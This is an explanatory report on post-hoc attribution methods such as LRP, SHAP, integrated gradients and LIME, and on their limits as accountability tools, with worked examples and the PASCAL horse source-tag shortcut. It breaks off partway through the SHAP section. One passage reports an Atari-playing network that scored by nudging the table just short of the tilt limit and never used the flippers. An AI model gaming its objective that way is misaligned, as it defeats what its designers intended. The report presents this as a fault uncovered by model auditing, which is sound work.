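# Post-hoc explanations of neural networks: what LRP, SHAP and similar methods reveal, and their limits as accountability tools

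## Background: attribution methods and what accountability asks of them

Post-hoc explanations of a neural network's outputs come from a separate procedure applied after training. Many are attributions, which give each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. Computer scientists working on explanation have mostly wanted to debug their models, while legal scholars, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell observed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), have wanted to assess whether a decision was lawful, contest it and settle who is liable. Whether attribution scores can serve those legal purposes depends on what they measure and what accountability requires.

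### From a network to a decision

A neural network is treated here as a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns a score F(x). The features of a loan application might include income and outstanding debt, and those of a photograph are the brightness values of its pixels. The network computes the score by passing the features through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, using weights learned in training, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. This function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

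Turning a model's score into a decision takes another step. A lender may refuse everyone whose score falls below a threshold, while an image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. Attribution methods explain the score. They don't account for the threshold the lender chose, even though lowering it would turn some refusals into loans.

Some models, such as linear regressions and small decision trees, need no separate explanation because anyone can read their weights or rules. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls such models interpretable and keeps "explainable" for black boxes that post-hoc methods make approximately understandable, though it concedes that usage varies a good deal. It also separates global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset, from local ones, which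 concern a single prediction. An applicant who has been refused wants a local explanation, because a feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may have played no part in that refusal, and one that matters little overall may have been important to it.

### Attribution on a linear model

Attribution is easiest to define where the model is a weighted sum, F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Feature i then contributes

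wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ),

its weight times the distance between its actual value and its value in a reference input x′, the baseline.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model of savings. Capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. Putting $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second yields $115,000. Against a baseline of no investment, x₁ contributed $105,000 and x₂ contributed $10,000. The weights give the opposite ranking, since a further dollar in the second investment returns nearly ten times as much. Both rankings are correct, because the weights show where the next dollar should go, while the contributions show where the existing capital came from. An explanation is of little use if readers can't tell which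 of these it reports.

The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is a typical investor who holds $95,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the contributions become $5,250 and $10,000. The second investment now contributes more, although neither the model nor the investor has changed.

When people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use a baseline input to represent that absence, and for image networks they suggest an all-black picture. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) liken an attribution without a baseline to a speed without a reference object, and criticize most of the field for leaving the baseline unstated. They also show that a black picture is not fully neutral, because an object detector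 that receives one still returns bounding boxes and class scores. Choosing a baseline is even harder for loan applications, since an absent income could mean zero, the average applicant's income or the average successful applicant's income, and each choice can yield a different explanation of the same refusal.

The contributions in the savings example add up. Against the typical investor they total $15,250, which is exactly the gap between $115,000 and the $99,750 that the typical investor would have. This property is completeness:

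a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′),

where aᵢ is the score of feature i. The literature on LRP calls a closely related property conservation, and game theorists call it efficiency. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving the size and sign of a score their meaning: a score of −12 stands for twelve points lost relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a sanity check, most clearly desirable where someone uses the number itself, as an insurer does in setting a premium. But it is a weak guarantee. It fixes the total and leaves the split open, so a method could load the whole difference onto a feature that the model ignores and still pass.

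The choice of method hardly matters for a linear model. Ancona and colleagues proved that five methods, including a basic form of LRP, give identical scores on linear models if all use a baseline of zero. They also proved that on any nonlinear model, none of the five can correctly predict, for every group of features, how removing that group would change the output. A single number per feature cannot represent interactions between features. If a network refuses applicants only when low income and high debt occur together, no fact determines how much of the refusal is due to income alone, so the split each method gives depends on a convention.

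### The methods in brief

The simplest convention is the gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. It generalises the weights of a linear model. Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ, generalises the features' contributions in a linear model, with zero as an unstated baseline. If black is coded as 0, the pixels of a black ball on a white background therefore always receive zero attribution, however much the classifier depends on them.

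Both fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give nothing to the only feature there is, although that feature raised the output from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

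(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output. Completeness always holds for this method. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough to approximate the integral.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed that an image classifier's gradients can differ sharply between two pictures that look the same to a person. To smooth out these differences, they add random noise to a picture x, compute the gradient map M for each of n noisy copies, and average the maps: (1/n) Σ M(x + noise). They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. The averaged maps look cleaner, but the researchers judged this by eye because they had no ground truth, and a cleaner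 map may not be more accurate.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, whose inner layers keep the spatial layout of an image in grids called feature maps. It weights each map Aₖ in the last such layer by αₖ, the gradient of the class score averaged over that map. The heatmap is ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ). In the networks the paper describes, it has only 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the photograph. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap shows no evidence against the class.

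Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP have their own sections. LRP starts from the output and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons below it in proportion to what they fed in. SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in the output when that feature's value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known.

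Complete methods can still give different attributions. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both features and an input of x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the entire rise to x₁, because x₁ is smaller and sets the minimum. The Shapley calculation gives each feature ½, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

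The remaining methods need no access to the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes altered copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches. LIME runs the model on each copy and fits a small linear model g to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. Formally, g minimises L(F, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L is the error of g in the neighbourhood defined by πₓ and Ω penalises complexity. The weights of g are the explanation, but they don't indicate how far from the original input they still hold. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses this by replacing the weights with an if-then rule. A rule counts as an anchor if at least 95% of the altered inputs that satisfy it get the same prediction as the original. For one prediction of a model trained on loans from the Lending Club website,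 a credit score of 649 or below was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan".

A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter and colleagues imagine a lender telling an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Usually many such statements are true, about debt or length of employment as well as income, and someone has to choose which to give the applicant.

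### Accountability and four uses of an explanation

People use "accountability" loosely to cover most of good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gives it a narrower meaning that can be checked. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency does not qualify, since an organisation can publish everything without anyone in particular examining it. Handing over information to a forum is not enough either, unless the actor may face consequences.

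When a loan is refused, the actor is the lender, since a network has no obligations and faces no consequences. An attribution can therefore be at most part of what the lender presents to the forum. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts a distinction between an explanation, which describes how someone reached a decision, and a justification, which gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. Attributions contribute only to explanation. If an attribution shows that the applicant's postcode lowered their score by twelve points, it explains part of the refusal, but even a more refined attribution could not establish whether a lender may hold a postcode against anyone.

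How good an explanation has to be depends on who is using it and for what. A developer may use it to find faults in a model. A person affected by a decision may use it to understand the decision, to learn how to get a better one, or to contest it. A court or regulator may use it to review the decision. Developers looking for faults are the easiest to satisfy, because they can check a misleading explanation against the model and the data. In their work on LIME, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations gave high weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. This was only grounds for suspicion, but counting words in the training data confirmed the fault. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were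 in the "Atheism" class.

A person who wants to be informed has neither. Their explanation has to be short, true of the case in question and explicit about its baseline, because they cannot detect a mistake in it. They also need to know what recourse they have, meaning what change in their circumstances would bring a different decision, and attribution scores are a poor guide to this. For example, a large negative score for debt does not show how much debt a loan applicant would have to repay. A counterfactual explanation can give that amount, provided that it concerns something the person can change and that the lender keeps using the same model.

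*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which is forward-looking, from contestability, which is backward-looking because the person wants to show that the decision was wrong when the lender made it. Knowing that an income of £45,000 would have been enough helps with this if the lender recorded the applicant's income incorrectly. If the recorded £30,000 is correct, the applicant has learned what the model requires but does not yet have grounds to object. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning it must reflect what the model computed. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods cannot support a genuine challenge, since disputing a LIME or SHAP output means disputing an approximation of the model. This objection applies to LIME, which fits a second model and reports that model's weights, but much less to counterfactuals,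 which anyone with access to the model can verify by running it on the altered input.

Courts and regulators have the most demanding requirements. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) surveys when American law requires human decision-makers to explain their decisions. It concludes that a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Attribution scores bear on the first question, and a counterfactual shows whether one particular change would have altered the decision. To explain why similar cases came out differently, a reviewer also needs the other cases and explanations of them computed with the same method and baseline.

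Doshi-Velez and colleagues also found that society tends to demand an explanation only when there is reason to suspect an error. But a person who sees only an automated refusal may have little basis for suspicion. Once a review begins, the lender under examination will often be the one that ran the explanation method and chose its settings. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to repeat the calculation and try other baselines on the same model version and inputs, which is possible only if the lender kept both.

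## Layer-wise relevance propagation: a classifier that recognised horses by a source tag

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a model's weights and the output of every neuron, so only someone with full access to the model can run it or check the result. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) so that a human expert could verify what an image classification was based on. In 2019, several of the same researchers used it to expose a fault in a standard benchmark that had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

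### Passing relevance back from the output

LRP counts the whole of one output, such as the score for the class "horse", as relevance and passes it back layer by layer in proportion to what each neuron contributed. Let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, which is the output of i times the weight on the connection between them. The share of j's relevance that goes to i is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ,

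and the relevance of i is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The procedure stops at the inputs, where software usually colours the scores in as a heatmap.

The fractions at each neuron add up to one, so the scores in every layer add up to the same total, f(x). This property, called conservation, differs slightly from completeness, which requires scores to add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Bach and colleagues had in mind classifiers for which f(x) = 0 means complete uncertainty, so the sign of a score shows whether it is evidence for the class (positive) or against it (negative).

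A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + 2h₂.

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and y is 5. Going backwards, h₁ contributed 3 to the output and h₂ contributed 2, so these are their relevances. Of the 3 that reached h₁, 2 came from x₁ and 1 from x₂, and its relevance splits the same way. The neuron h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which add up to 1, so the fractions are 2 and −1. Its relevance of 2 therefore becomes 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. In total, x₁ scores 6 and x₂ scores −1, which add up to the output of 5, as they should.

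The negative score makes sense because raising x₂ increases h₁ but reduces h₂, which counts double in the output. Setting x₂ to 0 raises y from 5 to 6.

This basic rule is called LRP-0, and here it gives the same answer as gradient times input. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and multiplying by the inputs gives 6 and −1. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves that the two methods coincide on every network made of ReLU and max-pooling neurons (a max-pooling neuron passes on the largest of its inputs). For ReLU, this is because an active neuron's output equals the sum of its contributions, including the bias, so the output cancels the denominator in the formula. This leaves the product of the weights along each active path, which is the gradient. On such networks, LRP therefore differs from gradient times input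 only when the user departs from the basic rule.

### Choosing a rule

A good reason to depart from LRP-0 is that it becomes erratic when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel out. Suppose the input to the small network is (2, 1.99). Then h₂ is only 0.01 and its relevance is 0.02, but LRP-0 splits that relevance into 4 for x₁ and −3.98 for x₂. The final relevance scores are 6 and −1.99. If x₂ rises to 2.01, h₂ becomes 0 and the relevance scores become 2 and 2.01. The network's output is 4.01 in both cases. Two loan applicants with these inputs would have almost identical data and the same output, but would receive opposite accounts of what x₂ did. Gibaru and Nyiri measured a milder form of this on VGG-16, a well-known image network. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested.

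The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + ε × sign(Σᵢ zᵢⱼ)) × Rⱼ.

This has the most effect where the contributions nearly cancel, because ε is then large compared with their sum. But it also loses some relevance. With an exaggerated ε of 1 in the lower layer, the input (2, 1) gets scores of 3.5 and −0.25, which add up to 3.25 instead of 5.

Another remedy is to ignore negative contributions. Under the positive-only rule, all of h₂'s relevance goes to x₁, because x₂ lowered h₂. The scores for (2, 1) become 4 and 1. They still add up to 5, and they no longer jump when h₂ switches off. But x₂ now has a positive score for an output that it lowered. If x₂ were an applicant's debt, it would appear to count against the applicant under one rule and to help under the other, even though both rules satisfy conservation. Critics have also argued that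 heatmaps from positive-only rules may depend little on the network's upper layers.

Two further rules lie between these extremes. The alpha-beta rule distributes positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that add up to 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, while α = 2 and β = −1 keeps some of the negative evidence. The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, so raising γ from zero gradually moves the scores from LRP-0 towards the positive-only result. In the small network, the score of x₂ is 1 − 2/(1 + 2γ), which is negative for γ below ½, zero at ½ and positive above it. The sign of the score therefore depends on γ, which is a setting of the explanation method and not part of the model.

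Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, because the layers do different things. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used the positive-only rule in most layers of a network that played Atari video games. In the lowest layer, the game's black background has the value zero, so it contributes nothing and would always get zero relevance. They therefore used the w² rule there, which divides relevance according to the squared weights and disregards the pixel values. Another model first summarised patches of an image in histograms, so no weight linked a summary to any single pixel. For that step they used the flat rule, which gives every pixel in the patch an equal share and makes the heatmap coarser.

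The table gives the scores for the input (2, 1) when only the rule in the lower layer changes.

| Rule in the lower layer | How it divides a neuron's relevance | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | by contribution | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | by contribution, damped | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, γ = ½ | by contribution, positive weights enlarged | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Positive-only | by positive contribution | 4 | 1 | 5 |
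| w² | by squared weight | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The usual theoretical justification for the rules is deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point x₀ by its value there plus, for each input, the slope times the distance from x₀. If the function is zero at x₀, only the input terms remain, and they can serve as attributions. Bach and colleagues considered expanding the whole classifier once, whereas deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing the nonlinear network with a series of linear approximations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) derives the epsilon rule this way, taking x₀ = 0.

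The split for neuron h₂ depends heavily on the choice of x₀. There are many candidates because h₂ reaches zero wherever x₁ = x₂. Expanding around (0, 0) and using the slope on the active side gives terms of 2 and −1, which is the LRP-0 split. Expanding around (1, 1) gives 1 and 0, the positive-only split. The candidate nearest to the actual input, (1.5, 1.5), gives ½ and ½, the split of the w² rule. Each of these points acts as a baseline for h₂, so an LRP user who chooses rules also chooses baselines for many neurons, even without naming any. The theory shows where the rules come from but doesn't determine which one is right.

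Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, and warned that conservation alone does not make a decomposition meaningful. Their example was a rule that shares the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. It conserves relevance, but every input gets the same sign as the output, so no input can count as evidence against it. Gibaru and Nyiri have since shown that LRP-0, the positive-only rule and the alpha-beta rule solve the same optimisation problem with different references for how relevance should flow. On VGG-16, all of them conserved the output up to rounding error, but their heatmaps differed in sign, in how much relevance they left with the biases and in how faithful they were to the model. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network whose neurons can have negative outputs, the positive-only rule also lost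 part of the total relevance.

### The source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007, the benchmark with the hidden fault, was a set of 9,963 photographs on which researchers compared classifiers for 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two models. One was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a far larger collection, and then on PASCAL images. The other described small patches of a photograph by their patterns of light and dark, condensed the descriptions into a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector, and passed that list to a linear classifier. Although the second model is not a neural network, LRP applies to it because it also computes its output in layers.

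Over all 20 classes, the neural network was clearly better, with a mean average precision of 72.12% against 59.99% for the other model. Average precision measures how well a model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. For horses, the figures were 81.60% and 80.45%, and the researchers found no significant difference. Someone looking only at the test results would have concluded that both models recognised horses about equally well.

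The neural network's heatmap placed the relevance on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's placed most of it on a line of text in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. The researchers then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse images in the dataset. Samek and Müller (2019) explain in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that software had collected the benchmark's photographs from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often carried a copyright mark. Probably nobody had checked the thousands of images for these marks.

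The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, but it was coarse on this model and depended on the rules used to produce it. The researchers therefore tested the tag's effect by editing images. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The heatmap had helped them choose what to edit, but neither test relies on LRP, so someone who distrusts heatmaps entirely could repeat both and reach the same conclusion.

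That contribution was still considerable. The classifier had labelled the original photograph correctly, so no error prompted an inquiry. Measuring accuracy on held-out images could not reveal the fault either, because those images came from the same source and carried the same tags. Samek and Müller point out that a single heatmap can be enough to reveal such a fault, whereas measuring accuracy takes a large test set.

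The tag went unreported for years because nobody was looking, and a researcher who had covered up parts of the horse images one by one might well have found it without LRP. Lapuschkin and colleagues go too far when they treat those years of silence as clear evidence that one cannot analyse a model just by observing what it does.

The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats largely by the water in the lower part of the picture. Sails and hulls that hid the water received negative relevance, and the classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. To check whether these were isolated cases, the researchers used the boxes that PASCAL's annotators had drawn around each object to compare the average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes with that inside. The Fisher vector classifier generally relied more on the surroundings than the neural network did.

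They suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector model divides each picture into regions and describes each one separately, so it can easily learn to associate something in one corner with horses. The neural network had already seen zebras and sorrel horses in ImageNet, in much more varied settings. The difference therefore reflects the models' training histories as much as their designs, and it doesn't show that neural networks in general avoid this kind of error.

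One of the Atari networks behaved just as unexpectedly. It played Video Pinball better than people do, but its heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. Here too, explaining the heatmaps required another kind of evidence. Watching the games showed that the network never used the flippers. It repeatedly rolled the ball over a scoring switch by nudging the virtual table, always just short of the limit that ends the turn.

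### Searching a whole dataset for shortcuts

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a shortcut that affects few images is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps. SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and links similar ones. It then uses spectral clustering to group the linked heatmaps. The clustering produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large gap between two neighbouring ones indicates that the groups are well separated.

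SpRAy found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier and the class "horse". In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on the wooden hurdles of show-jumping courses. The remaining two were due to the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

It also found a fault in the neural network, which had done so well in the comparison. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the margins of oblong photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced a uniform strip of blue sky, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They again tested their suspicion by intervening, and filling the margins in another way strongly affected the network's output.

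In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested how well this works outside a showcase, with sobering results. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading the reactions of its questioners.) They trained image networks on nine datasets that each contained a known shortcut. Eight of the datasets had only 800 training images each, with just eight in each group that broke the pattern. One dataset consisted of celebrity portraits, which the network had to sort into smiling and not smiling. Every portrait carried a watermark, bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the rest. The network scored 94% on validation images with the same bias, but 51.3% on a balanced test set, hardly better than guessing.

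Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to work out which images contained the shortcut. It did very well on artificial images of small squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. It did poorly on the portraits, which closely resemble the horse case. The group for bold watermarks included 30 unsmiling portraits, but only a fifth of them had a bold watermark. For a second set of portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, they obtained no usable groups. In some datasets SpRAy sorted the images by something irrelevant to the test, such as the colour of the background or a black bar across a few tissue samples.

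The standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups. After trying many settings, the researchers had to plot the heatmaps as points on a plane and draw the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have found the same groups. They deliberately made the data difficult, with very few exceptions to learn from and a watermark that varied gradually instead of being present or absent. But real audits may well face such conditions, so a SpRAy analysis that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is sound.

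The study also compared five ways of repairing a biased network. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most successful overall, coming first on six of the nine datasets. It alters each training image until the network changes its decision, and a teacher judges whether the altered image belongs to the other class. If only the shortcut has changed, the image goes back into the training data with its original label. On the smiling portraits, this raised the average accuracy across the four combinations of expression and watermark from 51.3% to 79.6%. On one set of tissue images, it did not improve on the original 75.4%, while retraining the last layer on balanced data reached 81.8%.

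The ranking should be treated with caution because Bender helped to develop the winning method, and the teacher in the experiments was a second network trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert. The winning method also uses counterfactual images and needs no SpRAy groups. In these experiments, finding the shortcut was often harder than removing it. A rival method that needs to know which images contain the shortcut reached 68.7% on the smiling portraits with the correct labels, but only 57.0% with labels from SpRAy.

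### LRP for transformers

Bach and colleagues designed LRP for networks in which each neuron adds up inputs with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that don't fit this pattern, most importantly attention. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. Attention updates this list with a weighted average of lists called values, one for each token it can draw on. The model computes the weights of this average afresh for every text, rather than keeping them fixed after training.

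The average is therefore a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, and a naive backward pass counts the result twice. Take a simple product u × v. Gradient times input gives uv to the first factor and uv again to the second, so the scores add up to double the output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, an early attempt at a remedy, shows that matrix multiplication breaks conservation and rescales the scores to restore it. AttnLRP, a set of rules that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, divides the relevance equally between the two factors. As Lee and Millan Arias set it out, if O = A × V is the product of the attention weights and the values, the weight Aⱼᵢ receives

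Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ × Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε),

where the 2 in the denominator does the halving.

Attention weights come from a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Raising one raw score lowers all the other weights, so a weight's relevance cannot all go to its own raw score. AttnLRP gives the raw score xᵢ a relevance of xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where sᵢ is the softmax output and Rᵢ is that output's relevance. This formula accounts for the effect of each score on the other weights, but the results need not add up to the incoming relevance. For raw scores of 1 and 0, with all the relevance on the first output, only about 27% of it reaches the raw scores. The rest goes to the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which is not an input.

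Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They subtract the mean from a group of numbers and divide by the standard deviation, so both (1, 3) and (10, 30) become (−1, 1). Because scaling all the inputs together does not change the output, their gradient-times-input scores sum to almost zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that conservation never holds here and calls the effect "relevance collapse". A common fix is to pass the relevance through the layer unchanged. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) does this to trace a model's answers back to the image and text they came from.

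Researchers took several years to assemble a full set of LRP rules for transformers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank the parts of an attention layer but did not trace relevance back to the words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the ordinary neural layers that alternate with attention. With the later rules, researchers can score individual neurons as well as words. For example, *CRANE* (2026) uses them to look for neurons that matter for a particular language.

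Software remained an obstacle, because each new architecture needed its own adapted version of the model. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias built, attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and multiplication, which are far fewer than the types of layer. Its 47 rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 different models. Standard software saves only the values it needs to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b requires neither a nor b, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP therefore postpones this step, continues through the network until it can recover the missing values, and then divides the relevance.

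Lee and Millan Arias also tested whether the resulting scores were faithful by deleting pixels in order of relevance and measuring how much faster the class score fell when they started with the most relevant pixels than with the least relevant. On VGG-16 their system scored 1.77, against 1.69 for a specialised LRP program. This kind of generality is valuable to a reviewer because it makes the method more likely to run on whatever model a company uses.

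Each elementary operation still needs a convention for dividing relevance. Transformers repeatedly add a layer's input to its output. If the two are 100 and −99, dividing relevance in proportion to contribution turns a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) warns that scores can explode this way even though their sum stays correct. Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing by absolute size instead, which gives about 0.50 to each. This keeps the scores stable, but it gives the term that lowered the result the same sign as the one that raised it. Bach and colleagues had used this division in 2015 to show that a rule can conserve relevance and still mislead.

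## SHAP: a model whose deciding feature scores zero

Anyone who uses LRP has to choose among its rules, and the choice can reverse the sign of a score. SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, also requires a choice, even though it rests on a theorem from game theory showing that only one way of sharing out a total has certain desirable properties. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the theorem to machine learning, and SHAP is now one of the most widely used explanation methods. The theorem applies only after someone has decided what a model would output given only some of the features. Researchers disagree about how to decide this, and the decision can change which features get any credit.

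### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what several players earn together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Game theorists call any group of players S a coalition and write v(S) for what it earns. The Shapley value of player i is

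φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of players and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee tested the idea on people they recruited online. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, adding the fever first raises the score by 5, and adding the cough then lowers it by 3. In the other order, the cough adds 5 and the fever subtracts 3. Averaging the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1. The participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME, which fits a small linear model around one case. However, the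 researchers had asked them to assign credit for the score, the problem Shapley set out to solve.

The Shapley formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to what the full group earns. Symmetry requires equal values for two players who add the same amount to every coalition, and the dummy axiom requires a value of zero for a player who never adds anything. Additivity requires a player's value in two games combined to equal the sum of the player's values in each. This last axiom is the least obvious. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that without it, one could give an equal share to every player who contributes anything.

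Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list of properties. Their local accuracy is the same as completeness, and missingness gives zero to a feature that is absent from the input. Consistency means that a feature's score can't fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition. They believed that these properties made symmetry redundant, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. The model is f = x₁x₂x₃, the input is three ones, and each feature is nearly always 0 in other cases. A method that always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives almost all the credit to x₃, because the product stays near 0 until x₃ is added. This method has all three properties, yet the Shapley values are about ⅓ each. The theorem holds if symmetry is added back to the list.

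### Turning features into players

A model is not yet a game. A network with ten inputs cannot run on three of them, so someone has to supply a value function, a rule for v(S) when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee defined it as a conditional expectation,

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the average output over all cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S. With no features known, this is the average output over everyone. With all of them known, it is the applicant's own output. The scores therefore account for the gap between the two:

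f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + … + φₙ.

Conditional expectations are hard to estimate because few people in any dataset share an applicant's exact income and debt. Lundberg and Lee therefore approximated them by assuming that the features are independent. The software keeps the applicant's values for the features in S, fills in the rest from background data (a sample of other cases) and averages the outputs. This gives the marginal value function, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], in which the remaining features follow their usual distribution regardless of the values in S.

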